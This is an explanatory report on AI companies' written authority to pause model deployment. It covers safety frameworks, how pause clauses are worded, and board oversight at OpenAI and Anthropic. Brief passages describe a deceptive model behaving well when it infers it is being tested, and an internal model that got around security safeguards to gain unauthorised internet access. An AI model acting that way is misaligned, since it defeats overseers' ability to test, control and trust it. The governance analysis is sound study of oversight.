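# Corporate authority to pause AI deployment and commitments to change systems after harm

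## What does it mean for a company to give itself authority to pause deployment?

Since 2023, companies that build large AI models have published safety frameworks, in which they list the severe dangers they are worried about, the tests they will run, and the circumstances in which they will delay, restrict or withdraw a model. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, followed in December with its Preparedness Framework. "Deployment" here means making a system available for use by the public, selected customers or the developer's own staff. A deployment pause is a temporary stop to a release, or to the use of a system already released, until stated conditions are met.

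A company can already stop selling its own product whenever it likes, and a developer that runs a model on its own servers can cut off access without asking anyone's permission. It is therefore not obvious what a written authority to pause deployment adds.

### What the writing adds

It partly means specifying who in the company can stop a launch, which may otherwise be unclear. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), a Safety Advisory Group drawn from across the company weighs the evidence and recommends a decision to the chief executive or a designee, who decides. The board of directors can then reverse that decision. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says Board Can Overrule CEO on Safety of New AI Releases* (2023), this meant directors could hold back a model that management had judged safe. In its first RSP, Anthropic (2023) created a Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff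 member who must ensure that the company carries out its commitments and who reports any shortfall to the board each quarter.

Putting the authority in writing can also protect the person who uses it. Industrial safety has much more experience of this than AI does. At Hanford, a US nuclear site, the Department of Energy's *Stop Work Policy for Hanford Site Contractors* (2013) gives every worker, whoever employs them, the "responsibility and authority" to stop dangerous work at once without fear of reprisal. A template that the United Steelworkers union offers to employers (USW, 2024) goes further and rules out discipline or lost pay even if the hazard turns out not to have existed. People who act on suspicion will sometimes be wrong, and if they lose pay for being wrong, they will wait until they are certain. According to the trade magazine Safety+Health, US law lets workers refuse a dangerous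 task of their own but doesn't give them the same protection when they stop someone else's. An AI researcher with doubts about a launch is usually trying to stop someone else's work. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gave ordinary staff a stop-work power in 2023. Anthropic promised them only a way to report breaches of the policy anonymously.

A company's authority to pause also matters to people outside it. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, developed the idea of a responsible scaling policy (RSP) under its earlier name, ARC Evals. In *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), METR hoped that adopting one would be a "strong and reliable signal" of how a developer would behave when its models became too dangerous. Customers that have built products on a model need to know that it might become unavailable. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams,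 2023) advised developers to write that possibility into their contracts. Developers also have to prepare. In 2023, Anthropic committed to managing its finances so that it could bear a halt in training or a long wait before release.

Finally, publishing a commitment lets others hold the company to it, though how firmly depends on the document. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) records that California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for catastrophic risk. Anthropic addresses that law with a separate Frontier Compliance Framework and describes its RSP as voluntary. A company can also take back authority it has granted itself. Under the 2023 text, Anthropic could amend the RSP with its board's approval, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body with a role in choosing directors.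 That process makes changes slower and more visible, but Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still reached version 3.1 by April of this year.

### Ability, authority and obligation

A company can have the technical ability to stop a system, the authority to order a stop, or the obligation to order one without having the other two. Discussions of "pausing" tend to treat all three as the same thing.

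The authority to pause deployment is separate from the ability to pause it and the obligation to pause it. Suppose a company sells a coding assistant, and one night the engineer on call sees it helping someone break into a hospital's network. She could shut it down with a single command, but nobody has told her that she may, and no rule requires anyone to. The company has only the ability to pause. Now suppose the company had given its head of safety a signed mandate to halt the assistant at his discretion, but had already let customers download copies to run on their own machines. He would have the authority, but no way to stop those copies and no duty to try. If the company had instead publicly promised to withdraw the assistant after any such attack, but had named no one to give the order and had already released the copies, it would have an obligation it couldn't meet.

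Real policies mix pause authority, pause obligations and the ability to pause. Under OpenAI's 2023 framework, the board "may reverse a decision". This is pause authority, a recognised right to stop something, with no promise to use it. The same framework allowed OpenAI to deploy only models whose risk it rated "medium" or lower after safeguards. This is a pause obligation, a commitment to stop when a stated condition holds. Anthropic's promise to document and test its procedures for restricting access to its more dangerous models concerns the ability to pause.

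On paper, an obligation to pause is much stronger than an authority to pause, because it removes the discretion that commercial pressure can influence. But someone still has to decide whether the condition for pausing has been met. OpenAI's leadership had the final say, subject to the board, on the risk ratings that would trigger the company's own obligation. A strict rule whose trigger depends on the company's own judgment can leave the company about as free as it was before. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), draws the distinction between authority and obligation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he writes that whether humans lose control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back.

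### What a company can pause, and how

On 30 November 2026, "Anthropic has paused" meant more than one thing. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported a pause on the general release of new advanced models, meaning their deployment to any customer rather than only to selected partners. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported that the company had also delayed pre-training its next model until at least January. Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. Anthropic would also try waiting 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. This wait is a pause on one kind of internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that built it. In his essay, Amodei called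 stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", which is hard to reconcile with the news reports unless one specifies what is being paused in each case.

Limited release falls between internal use and general release. Anthropic made its Mythos Preview model available to launch partners for defensive security work, and then to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. OpenAI's 2023 framework treated restriction to trusted parties as a possible safeguard in itself, so a model can be withheld from the public while trusted parties use it daily. A developer can also leave a model running and remove one feature. O'Brien and colleagues list options that include output filters, a shorter context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once), caps on the number of requests, bans on particular uses and blocks on particular users.

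Which of these a company should stop depends on where the danger comes from. Anthropic's first RSP separated deployment risks, which arise when people use a model, from containment risks, which arise from merely possessing it, because a thief might copy it or it might escape during internal use. Withholding a model from customers does nothing about theft. It also wouldn't have dealt with the incident behind OpenAI's delay to training in September 2026, in which, Lotz reports, an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. The term "deployment" doesn't always cover internal use. OpenAI defined it in 2023 as release "for external impact", while METR wrote of developers that might have to refrain from deploying a system "including internally". A promise not to deploy a dangerous model may therefore still allow a company's own engineers to use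 it, depending on the definition.

The form of the stop also matters, mostly because it determines who is affected. A delay falls mainly on the developer, because customers don't have the model yet. A suspension temporarily takes away a model that people already use. A rollback replaces the problematic model with an older or weaker one. METR quotes a 2025 version of the RSP in which Anthropic planned to do this if it could not otherwise contain the risk, and to restore the stronger model once its safeguards met the required standard. Permanent withdrawal is not a pause, though it may well begin as one. The most extreme option that O'Brien and colleagues include is destroying the model.

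They prefer narrower measures when those are enough, because customers come to depend on a model. In one of their imagined cases, a developer raises the number of requests that users can make per hour, and people discover that autonomous agents built on the model now work properly. Some people use these agents in a campaign to destabilise a small country's government. The developer restores the old limit for everyone except pre-approved customers in critical fields such as emergency services and energy. It lifts the limit some months later, after identifying the culprits and tightening its controls.

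These measures stop working once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how the model behaves. When customers use a model over the internet, every request passes through the developer's computers, where the developer can refuse it. But anyone who downloads the weights can run the model on their own hardware, copy it and pass it on. The developer can take down the download page, but it can't disable the copies. It also can't rely on the model's training to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic noted in 2023 that such training can "almost certainly" be undone for less than one percent of what it cost to train the model. O'Brien and colleagues therefore exclude open models from their scheme, calling the restrictions "largely unenforceable" for them. A developer can pause an open-weight model effectively only before releasing it. Theft of the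 weights has the same effect as publishing them, which is why safety frameworks devote so much space to guarding them.

### Predicted risk and demonstrated harm

A company might stop a system because it expects harm or because harm has happened. Safety frameworks deal almost entirely with expected harm. They mainly use capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer must have stronger safeguards in place. Safeguards include training a model to refuse harmful requests, detecting misuse, restricting access and protecting the model's weights.

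Under OpenAI's 2023 thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, for example, a model was rated "medium" if it gave useful help to experts who wanted to make a known weapon, and "high" if it let someone with an introductory undergraduate course make one. OpenAI planned to rate every model twice, once without safeguards and once with them, and only the second rating determined whether it could release the model. Crossing a threshold therefore paused deployment only while the model's abilities exceeded what its safeguards could contain.

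Anthropic's first RSP sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels used by laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. The company would test a model every time its effective compute (roughly, the computing power used to train it, adjusted for better training methods) grew fourfold, and at least every three months. It meant to set a warning threshold about sixfold below the level of real concern, so that a model could not become dangerous between two tests. If a model reached the threshold, training could continue only if the next level's protections were ready. Otherwise, Anthropic would pause training and check whether the test had been too cautious. If the danger was real, training would stay paused until the protections were ready. If a model had already passed the next level, the company would lock down the weights, and senior executives would meet to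 decide whether to delete them.

All of this depends on the tests, and METR conceded in 2023 that nobody could be sure of building tests that catch early warnings without constantly raising false alarms. O'Brien and colleagues give reasons to expect tests to miss some risks. Testers cannot reproduce everything a model will meet in the world, a deceptive model might behave well when it infers that it is being watched, and users may later attach tools that make a released model far more capable than it was when the developer tested it. Under Anthropic's first policy, if a released model proved more capable than the tests had suggested, the company would stop offering it to new customers and look for serious risks in existing uses, though it expected that it would rarely have to withdraw a model. The company would take these steps in response to risk, even if nobody had been harmed.

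Demonstrated harm is harm that has occurred and that someone has traced to a system, to a stated standard of proof. The company doesn't have to predict the harm, but someone has to establish what caused it, which can be difficult. If a patient follows a chatbot's advice and gets worse, the cause may be the illness, the advice, or both. Anthropic limited its 2023 commitments to catastrophes on the order of "thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage", and OpenAI set a similar threshold. A product could injure many people, one at a time, without coming near either threshold, so a promise to change a system after it has hurt someone needs separate wording.

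### From the White House to Seoul

Companies promised to test their models before they promised to act on the results. In July 2023 several of them accepted the eight voluntary commitments set out in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*. They agreed to share information about risks, secure unreleased weights, report publicly on their models' limits, and carry out red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to draw harmful behaviour out of a model. None of the commitments requires a company to withhold a model, whatever the testers find.

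Anthropic added that consequence two months later. It would pause the training of more capable models, or delay their deployment, whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow its own safety procedures. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, an Anthropic statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, called this "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the RSP. METR's general account, published a week after the RSP took effect, allowed for an indefinite pause if a model's abilities were extreme enough, and warned that voluntary commitments would not be enough to contain the risks. OpenAI's framework, in December, was more reluctant in tone, describing a pause as the "last resort".

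The idea became an industry pledge in May 2024, when sixteen companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and China's Zhipu.ai, signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each agreed to publish a safety framework with thresholds beyond which it would consider a severe risk intolerable. "In the extreme", the signatories would not "develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The companies set the thresholds themselves, with input from governments "as appropriate", and may change their approach if they explain the change publicly. The pledge covers only predicted risk and does not commit them to change a system that has already done harm.

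Researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, wanted regulators themselves to be able to block a release. They argued that evaluations are "meaningless" without such powers, as quoted in ITPro's *Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, and Google just promised to halt AI development*. Four more companies had joined the pledge by December 2025, when METR counted twelve published frameworks. Nine contained conditions for halting deployment, and eight for halting development.

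## What must a written pause commitment specify?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes "if-then commitments", in which a developer commits to taking a stated step if a model reaches a stated level of danger, as a key part of safety frameworks. A company could use the same form without committing itself to anything by publishing the sentence "we may pause deployment if serious harm is shown". Readers would not know what counts as serious, who has to show the harm, or who decides.

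A workable pause clause specifies nine things: the trigger, the standard and burden of proof, the decision-maker, the scope, the time limit for deciding, the resumption test (the evidence required before a pause ends), exceptions and overrides, disclosure requirements, and the procedure for amending the clause.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written for an imaginary developer, covers most of what a pause commitment must specify. METR based it mainly on the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It is an example of fuller drafting, but METR does not believe that it "reduces risks to acceptable levels". Under its three-sentence pause clause, a developer that finds a risk unacceptable, or likely to become so soon, "will not proceed" with developing, releasing or using the model until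 further safeguards make the risk acceptable. If the model is already on the market, the developer will "restrict, withdraw, or recall the model as necessary". The developer then repeats its risk assessment before going on.

### The trigger

If a clause doesn't define its trigger, anyone who wants to keep selling the product can argue that the trigger hasn't been met. METR's example addresses this by tying its triggers to measurements, so people who disagree about how dangerous a model is can still agree on whether it has met one. A model reaches the first tier for cyberattacks when it has a 50% success rate on hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours, and the next tier when it does the same on 40-hour challenges.

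Developers sometimes remove numbers from their thresholds when they revise their safety frameworks. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of the major frameworks and found that Google DeepMind had set a threshold at AI research "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". The later version has only "substantially accelerating from historical rates", which is much harder to check.

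Measured thresholds catch only dangers that somebody anticipated. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies against 65 criteria, and none got more than 10% for its process for finding new kinds of risk. O'Brien and colleagues recommend adding a manual trigger so that staff can restrict a model that has not crossed a preset threshold.

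A trigger based on test results also doesn't cover harm that appears after release. METR's example addresses this by requiring the developer to write down, before launch, the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for going ahead "would no longer hold". The company therefore states what would change its mind before it has customers to lose. If a serious incident or near miss later undermines those reasons, the developer must update its report on the model.

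### Proving danger and proving safety

The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be, and the burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence falls short. A commitment to pause "if serious harm is shown" puts the burden on whoever wants the pause, so the product stays on sale if the tests are inconclusive or nobody ran them. The EU Code puts the burden on the developer. As METR quotes the Code, signatories "will only proceed" if they have determined that the risks are acceptable, so they must wait if the tests are inconclusive.

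Suppose a company's testers estimate a 30% chance (an invented figure) that a new model would give a novice real help with a biological weapon. The company can release the model if its policy requires a pause only when such help is more likely than not, but must hold it back on the same evidence if the policy requires a pause whenever the company "cannot rule out" such help. The burden of proof also affects how much testing gets done, because a company that must show safety needs the tests to launch, while one that may launch unless somebody proves danger has little reason to look hard for it.

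METR's example applies this approach to biological weapons. The developers of Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think added safeguards because their models might have reached the danger level, without confirming that they had. The hypothetical developer in METR's example presumes that any model scoring similarly to these on biological tests has reached that level, unless better evidence, such as a laboratory study, indicates otherwise.

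Read literally, "cannot rule out" would stop every release, because nobody can rule out a risk completely. The phrase needs a standard, either a probability or a list of required evidence. In April 2025 METR proposed that the developer could accept a risk only if the risk measured well below the unacceptable tier, the safeguards were "demonstrated to be effective and robust", safety margins covered the uncertainty, and, in high-stakes cases, independent verification supported the assessment. By August METR had dropped these conditions, following changes in the final EU Code, and the pause applied if the developer's process "reveals" an unacceptable risk. That wording moves some of the burden back towards proving danger. The summary at the front of the same document still let the developer proceed only when it deemed the risk acceptable, so the two passages could lead to different decisions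 when there is little evidence.

Some other industries require the developer to make a safety case, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes as reasoning and evidence that a system is safe enough for the setting in which people will use it. Six British industries use the method, according to *Safety Cases* (2024). It emerged after accidents between the 1960s and 1980s, when critics argued that fixed rules did not encourage developers to assess the safety of their systems as a whole. In *Affirmative safety*, Wasil, Clymer and Krueger (2024) argue that AI developers should likewise have to show that their systems stay within risk limits set by regulators.

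Critics object that safety cases can give false assurance, since a good one is very hard to write and just as hard to review. This is a particular problem if a company both writes and approves the case. For models that could speed up AI research, METR's example calls for approval from a governance board and an outside organisation.

### "May", "will" and "will where appropriate"

A company that writes "we may pause" commits to nothing, because it could already pause. "We will pause" is a commitment the company can break, so outsiders can check whether it has kept it. Adding "where appropriate" makes "will" no stronger than "may", unless the policy also specifies who judges what is appropriate and by what test.

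Published frameworks vary in how firmly they commit companies to pausing. In 2025, Microsoft wrote that it "will pause development and deployment" if it found a risk it could not sufficiently mitigate. xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if risks were "material and unjustifiable", which left xAI to judge both the risk and the response. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing. Four of the twelve companies scored 50% on whether they had a clear policy of halting until their safeguards were good enough, and the other eight scored 25% or less.

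Under METR's clause, the developer "will not proceed" with an unreleased model but withdraws a released one only "as necessary". A drafter who wanted equal protection against harm after release would have to define "necessary".

Firm wording also achieves little if a commitment is vague about what it requires. Magic, which builds coding models, is closer to an application maker than most companies with a safety framework. Under its policy, if its tests detect dangerous capabilities, safeguards "will be required in order to make our models available for wide use". It gave two examples, refusal training and output monitoring, and promised the full list later. Until that list exists, nobody outside Magic can tell whether it has met the requirement.

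### Who decides, what stops and how soon

A written pause commitment must name who makes the decision. Otherwise, each manager can assume that it belongs to someone else. Stelling and colleagues found it unclear across the industry who had the final say or a veto. METR's example gives oversight to a board-level committee or other independent body, and separates the risk officer from research and product development.

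If a pause clause doesn't define its scope, a company can announce a pause while stopping very little. For example, it might close its public app while business customers keep using the same model. *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, which Partnership on AI drew up with companies, academics and civil society groups, recommends that developers of the most advanced models set criteria for when to restrict, suspend or retire one. The word "pause" alone can leave unclear which of these actions is meant. METR's clause covers development and use as well as release, so it also applies to models that only the developer's staff can use.

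METR's clause sets no deadline for deciding whether to pause, which is its most serious gap. A company that is still investigating has not yet found the risk unacceptable, so it can keep the product on sale for as long as the investigation lasts. METR does set deadlines for reporting incidents to the authorities: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to someone's health. Barring exceptional circumstances, these periods start when the developer learns that its model has a "known or reasonably likely causal relationship" with the incident. A deadline for deciding on a pause could work in the same way. It would also need a default in case the company missed it. Pausing by default would make the company bear the consequences of its delay, which would fall on users if the product stayed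 on sale.

### Ending a pause, and getting around one

Without a resumption test, a pause may end as soon as the press loses interest, or drag on because nobody knows what would be enough to end it. Microsoft's 2025 pause was to last until mitigation practices "evolve to meet the risk", a condition nobody can measure. Measurable standards for safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's refusals), are rare, and Stelling and colleagues gave no company more than 10% for setting them. xAI did publish some figures. Its policy, as quoted by METR, was to deploy a model only if it answered fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. A company could use a figure like that to decide when a pause ends. METR's example has a different test for biological and chemical risks: the developer must verify that thousands of hours of attempts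 have failed to find a jailbreak that works on everything.

A clause also needs written exceptions, because stopping a system can itself hurt people, and managers without written exceptions will improvise them. But an exception can also defeat the purpose of the commitment. For example, a competitor exception lets a developer relax a requirement because rivals are not meeting it. Stelling and colleagues warn that this could weaken standards across the industry over time.

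METR's example has a narrower exception, which allows a lighter process for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. The developer must meet listed conditions and record its reasons each time. If the older model no longer counts as a safe comparison, the developer has six months to find another or carry out the full assessment, which is a long time to rely on a failed comparison. An override, in which a named person sets the rule aside in a single case, similarly needs written reasons and an expiry date.

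### Disclosure and amendment

Unless a company reports its decisions, outsiders cannot tell whether a pause clause was never triggered or was ignored. Decisions not to pause are the easiest to hide because nothing visible happens. METR's example requires a report to the authorities for each model, explaining how the developer decided to go ahead, and a summary for the public.

A company that can rewrite its pause commitment at will can do so just before the commitment would apply. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) states that when Anthropic revised its policy in May 2025, "no external body could object, demand justification, or impose consequences".

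Zhu measured how often this kind of revision loosens a policy and how much of it companies admit. He traced 710 commitments across twelve revisions. Of the 306 existing commitments that changed in substance, 75% became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document. For eight of the revisions, the company had published some account of its changes. These accounts did not clearly identify 64% of the changes and did not mention 30% even in general terms. Companies failed to clearly identify 70% of the changes that weakened a commitment, compared with 52% of those that strengthened one. Language models did the first coding and all the independent checks, and they often disagreed with Zhu about whether a company had announced a change fully or only partly. The difference between 64% and 30% depends on that judgment, so the 30% figure is more reliable.

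California requires a published justification within 30 days of a material change, and the EU Code requires a changelog. Zhu objects that a company can satisfy both with a general explanation. He proposes that developers list every changed commitment and say whether it became stronger or weaker. In August 2025, METR did part of this for its own example by publishing a changelog with a link to a line-by-line comparison.

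### A constructed example

The company, the incident and the wording here are invented. A company sells an assistant that helps people manage their medicines at home. Three weeks after an update, a hospital reports that a patient took a double dose of a blood thinner on the assistant's advice. Two days later another hospital reports a second overdose, and this patient has died. The company finds the bad advice in its logs for the first case, but the second patient had deleted the conversation.

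If a company's policy is "we may pause deployment if serious harm is shown", the company can keep an AI assistant running after a death the assistant may have contributed to, without breaking the policy. The head of product can point out that nobody has shown what caused the death, and propose waiting months for the coroner's finding. Even if the coroner blames the assistant, the company can carry on, because the policy permits a pause but doesn't require one.

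Adding the missing elements one at a time changes what the company must do.

| Element | Wording added | Effect on the incident |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | "if two credible reports within 30 days link the assistant's advice to a death or hospital admission" | The second report starts the process |
| Burden and standard of proof | "and we cannot rule out that the advice contributed, meaning that we cannot put the chance below 5%" | The deleted conversation now counts in favour of a pause |
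| Obligation | "will" replaces "may" | Carrying on would break a public promise |
| Decision-maker | "the head of safety, or a named deputy, decides" | The head of product can object but cannot decide |
| Scope | "the pause covers all dosing advice, in every version" | Reminders and repeat orders keep working |
| Time limit | "within 24 hours of the second report, or the pause starts automatically" | Nobody can wait for the coroner |
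| Resumption test | "until we correct the cause and the assistant passes 1,000 cases chosen by an outside pharmacist" | Pressure from sales staff cannot end the pause |
| Override | "the chief executive may delay the pause once, in writing, for 48 hours, if stopping would endanger patients" | Lost revenue is not a valid reason |
| Disclosure | "we will publish the decision and our reasons within seven days, even if we do not pause" | Patients and doctors learn what happened |
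| Amendment | "we will list every change 30 days ahead, and no change applies to an open incident" | The company cannot rewrite the rule that week |

Under the full clause, the head of safety has one damning log and no information about the death. She can't put the chance below 5%, so dosing advice is switched off within a day. Engineers find that the update misread half-strength tablets and correct the error. The assistant then passes the pharmacist's test cases, and dosing advice returns after nine days.

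Suppose instead that a pharmacy had mislabelled the second patient's tablets, and that the bad advice to the first patient was a one-off. The full clause would still have taken dosing advice away from every user for days, and some might have guessed the wrong dose.

### The case for vague wording

False alarms like that are one reason to leave a company some discretion, and the immaturity of the science is another. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from an industry body, says frameworks have to prepare for "capabilities and risks that have not yet emerged", which makes precise triggers hard to write. Stelling and colleagues accept that discretion may be pragmatic for this reason. The AI Monitor's *The Voluntary Brake*, a commentary critical of Anthropic's retreat from hard stops, concedes that such stops may be too brittle when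 tests lag behind models and risk depends on where people use them.

METR's example shows how quickly a number can become outdated. In August 2025, a model reached the example's tier for automated AI research if it could succeed half the time on projects that take human experts eight hours. In November, the threshold was 40 hours.

Uncertainty about where to put a threshold justifies letting someone use judgment, but not giving that person unlimited time or letting them keep their reasons private. A company could promise that whenever a model might have reached a dangerous level, its head of safety will decide within 14 days whether to pause, and will publish the reasons. This promise leaves the outcome open, but everyone will know if the company breaks it. The AI Monitor makes a similar case for triggers that only escalate a decision, because without them "every decision can stay an ordinary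 business decision" until after the risk appears.

Deadlines and published reasons can't guarantee a good decision. A company with a fourteen-day deadline may publish a bland explanation on the last day and keep the system deployed. If the harm would be irreversible, outside criticism of that explanation comes too late. The case for pausing while the company decides is therefore much stronger for such a system than for a product whose mistakes the company can correct.

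## Who inside the company can stop a release?

A release decision begins with the staff who test the model. They report what they find, and more senior people decide what to do about it. At OpenAI and Anthropic, the decision takes this route:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who weighs the evidence | The Safety Advisory Group, which recommends a decision | Testing staff, while the Responsible Scaling Officer checks that the company keeps to its policy |
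| Who decides | The chief executive or a designee | Management, under the chief executive |
| Who can overrule management | The Safety and Security Committee and the board | The board |
| Who must be told | The Safety and Security Committee, about major releases | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, through risk reports |
| Who chooses the directors | The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit | The Trust chooses a majority, and the founders control the vote on the rest |

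An adviser who disagrees with the chief executive will lose the argument unless the directors intervene. The directors therefore matter most when management wants to release a system and the company's safety staff object.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board created its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. Chief executive Sam Altman was one of the directors leading it, so he was helping to oversee his own decisions. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). Altman left the committee later that year, and OpenAI made it an independent oversight committee under Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of Quora, Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general, and Nicole Seligman, formerly Sony's general counsel.

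OpenAI announced that the new committee would oversee launches "along with the full board", with "the authority to delay a release until safety concerns are addressed". The announcement did not make clear whether the committee could delay a launch if the rest of the board disagreed. In Fortune (2025), Kolter said it could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met", and management can refuse a request. But Fortune (2026) described the committee as holding a veto. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that follows OpenAI's restructuring, also describes a binding power to require safeguards "up to and including halting model releases".

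The campaign group bases its description on the agreements behind OpenAI's restructuring, which are better evidence than a remark in an interview. In October 2025 OpenAI became a public benefit corporation, a company with a legal duty to pursue a public purpose as well as profit. The OpenAI Foundation kept control of the company. It alone can appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them. The committee now belongs to the Foundation. Under the agreements, the company must consider only its mission when it makes safety and security decisions, so on paper an executive can't cite lost sales as a reason to refuse a delay.

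The committee has used its power at least once. In 2025 Kolter declined to say whether it had ever delayed a release, because its proceedings were confidential, but he later testified in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI, that it had delayed models. Not For Private Gain calls this "limited evidence" that the nonprofit is trying to do its job. Most companies have offered less, though this evidence emerged only because of a trial.

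The committee relies on OpenAI's leadership to brief it on the safety tests for major releases, so the executives whose decision it may need to reverse also choose what to emphasise. Three of its four members also sit on OpenAI's board, according to Fortune's 2025 report. That gives them a closer view of the business but also makes them partly responsible for its results.

Directors can also use a power correctly and still have their decision reversed. On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that employees revolted, investors applied heavy pressure, and Altman returned after four days. Most of the directors who had removed him then left. A critic quoted by Fortune in 2026 argued that they had "achieved the exact opposite of their mission, as they saw it", because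 the board members who cared about safety had gone and Altman had stayed.

That dispute was about trust in a chief executive, and delaying one model by a few weeks threatens far fewer people's jobs and savings. Kolter's committee delayed releases without causing a similar dispute. But employees and investors would have much more to lose from a long pause on a company's most valuable product, and they could put the same pressure on the directors.

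### Anthropic's board and Trust

Anthropic's directors and the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust learn about risks partly from the risk reports they receive, which the company publishes every three to six months. The reports cover the dangers of its models and explain whether the company has decided to continue developing and deploying them. Outside reviewers may also examine the reports. If a launch falls between two reports, the trustees may need another way to hear about it in time. The company's charter also entitles them to advance notice of some important board actions, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). A launch that management approved without a board vote might not require that notice.

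It is less clear what the trustees could do once they knew. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), the Swiss magazine Bilanz's version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, reported that the Trust can stop company decisions. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed before selling shares to the public, describes a more indirect power. The Trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the directors, but its special share carries no vote on general shareholder matters. To stop a release, the trustees would probably have to persuade the directors they had chosen or replace them, which could easily take longer than launching a model.

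The Trust must also fill its seats to have a majority. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the LessWrong contributor loops (2026), described the seven-seat board shortly before the share sale. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president, held two seats, and a director elected by investors held a third. The Trust had filled only three of its four. With one seat vacant, the six directors could have split evenly over whether to delay a model, and the chief executive, whom the board was supposed to check, would then have had the deciding vote.

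The trustees are more independent than most people with a say over a release. Anthropic (2026) says they hold no equity in the company. They serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, so executives can't replace them.

Anthropic's filing lists AI safety among the fields the trustees are meant to cover. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) profiles the four trustees serving at the time: Bernanke, the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, and a Harvard physicist. It doesn't mention a background in AI safety research for any of them. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls the Trust a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. Trustees without that background can still ask whether the company followed its own rules, but they will have to rely on someone else's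 judgment when a test result is disputed.

### The founders' vote and the cost of a pause

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, and the sale raised $81.3 billion, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Under the filing, a company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders gets one special share with 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, including the election of every director the Trust does not choose. Anthropic warned public shareholders that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote.

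Anthropic's leaders are to control the company through a "Founder LLC", according to *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* (Ya Libnan, 2026), a repost of a Reuters report. The company's stated reason is that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". In *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, a commentary for Fortune, Sharma (2026) advised investors to test whether the authority to pause a release "survives a missed revenue target".

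If Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer persuaded the company to hold back a model for three months and the company missed its target as a result, shareholders could sell their shares, but they couldn't elect a board that would dismiss the officer. The directors could also defend the pause legally. Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, they must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people affected by the company and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. The structure therefore protects a costly pause from investors for as long as the founders support it.

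If the founders opposed the pause, the officer would need the support of the directors chosen by the Trust. The founders have no vote on those directors, but Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. Anthropic is giving its employees a separate class of share that votes only on "certain limited matters". An earlier essay, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, raised a similar doubt because a supermajority of stockholders could amend the Trust and its powers. Loops examined the charter in force before the share sale, found no way for shareholders to override the Trust, and inferred that any such mechanism must be in the trust agreement, which was not public. Mowshowitz's conclusion deserves more weight because he used the later and fuller document.

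Employees could greatly influence a serious dispute. At OpenAI in 2023, they helped bring back the chief executive. Anthropic's staff might side with a safety officer instead, since many presumably joined for the company's stated mission. But a long pause could also cost them money.

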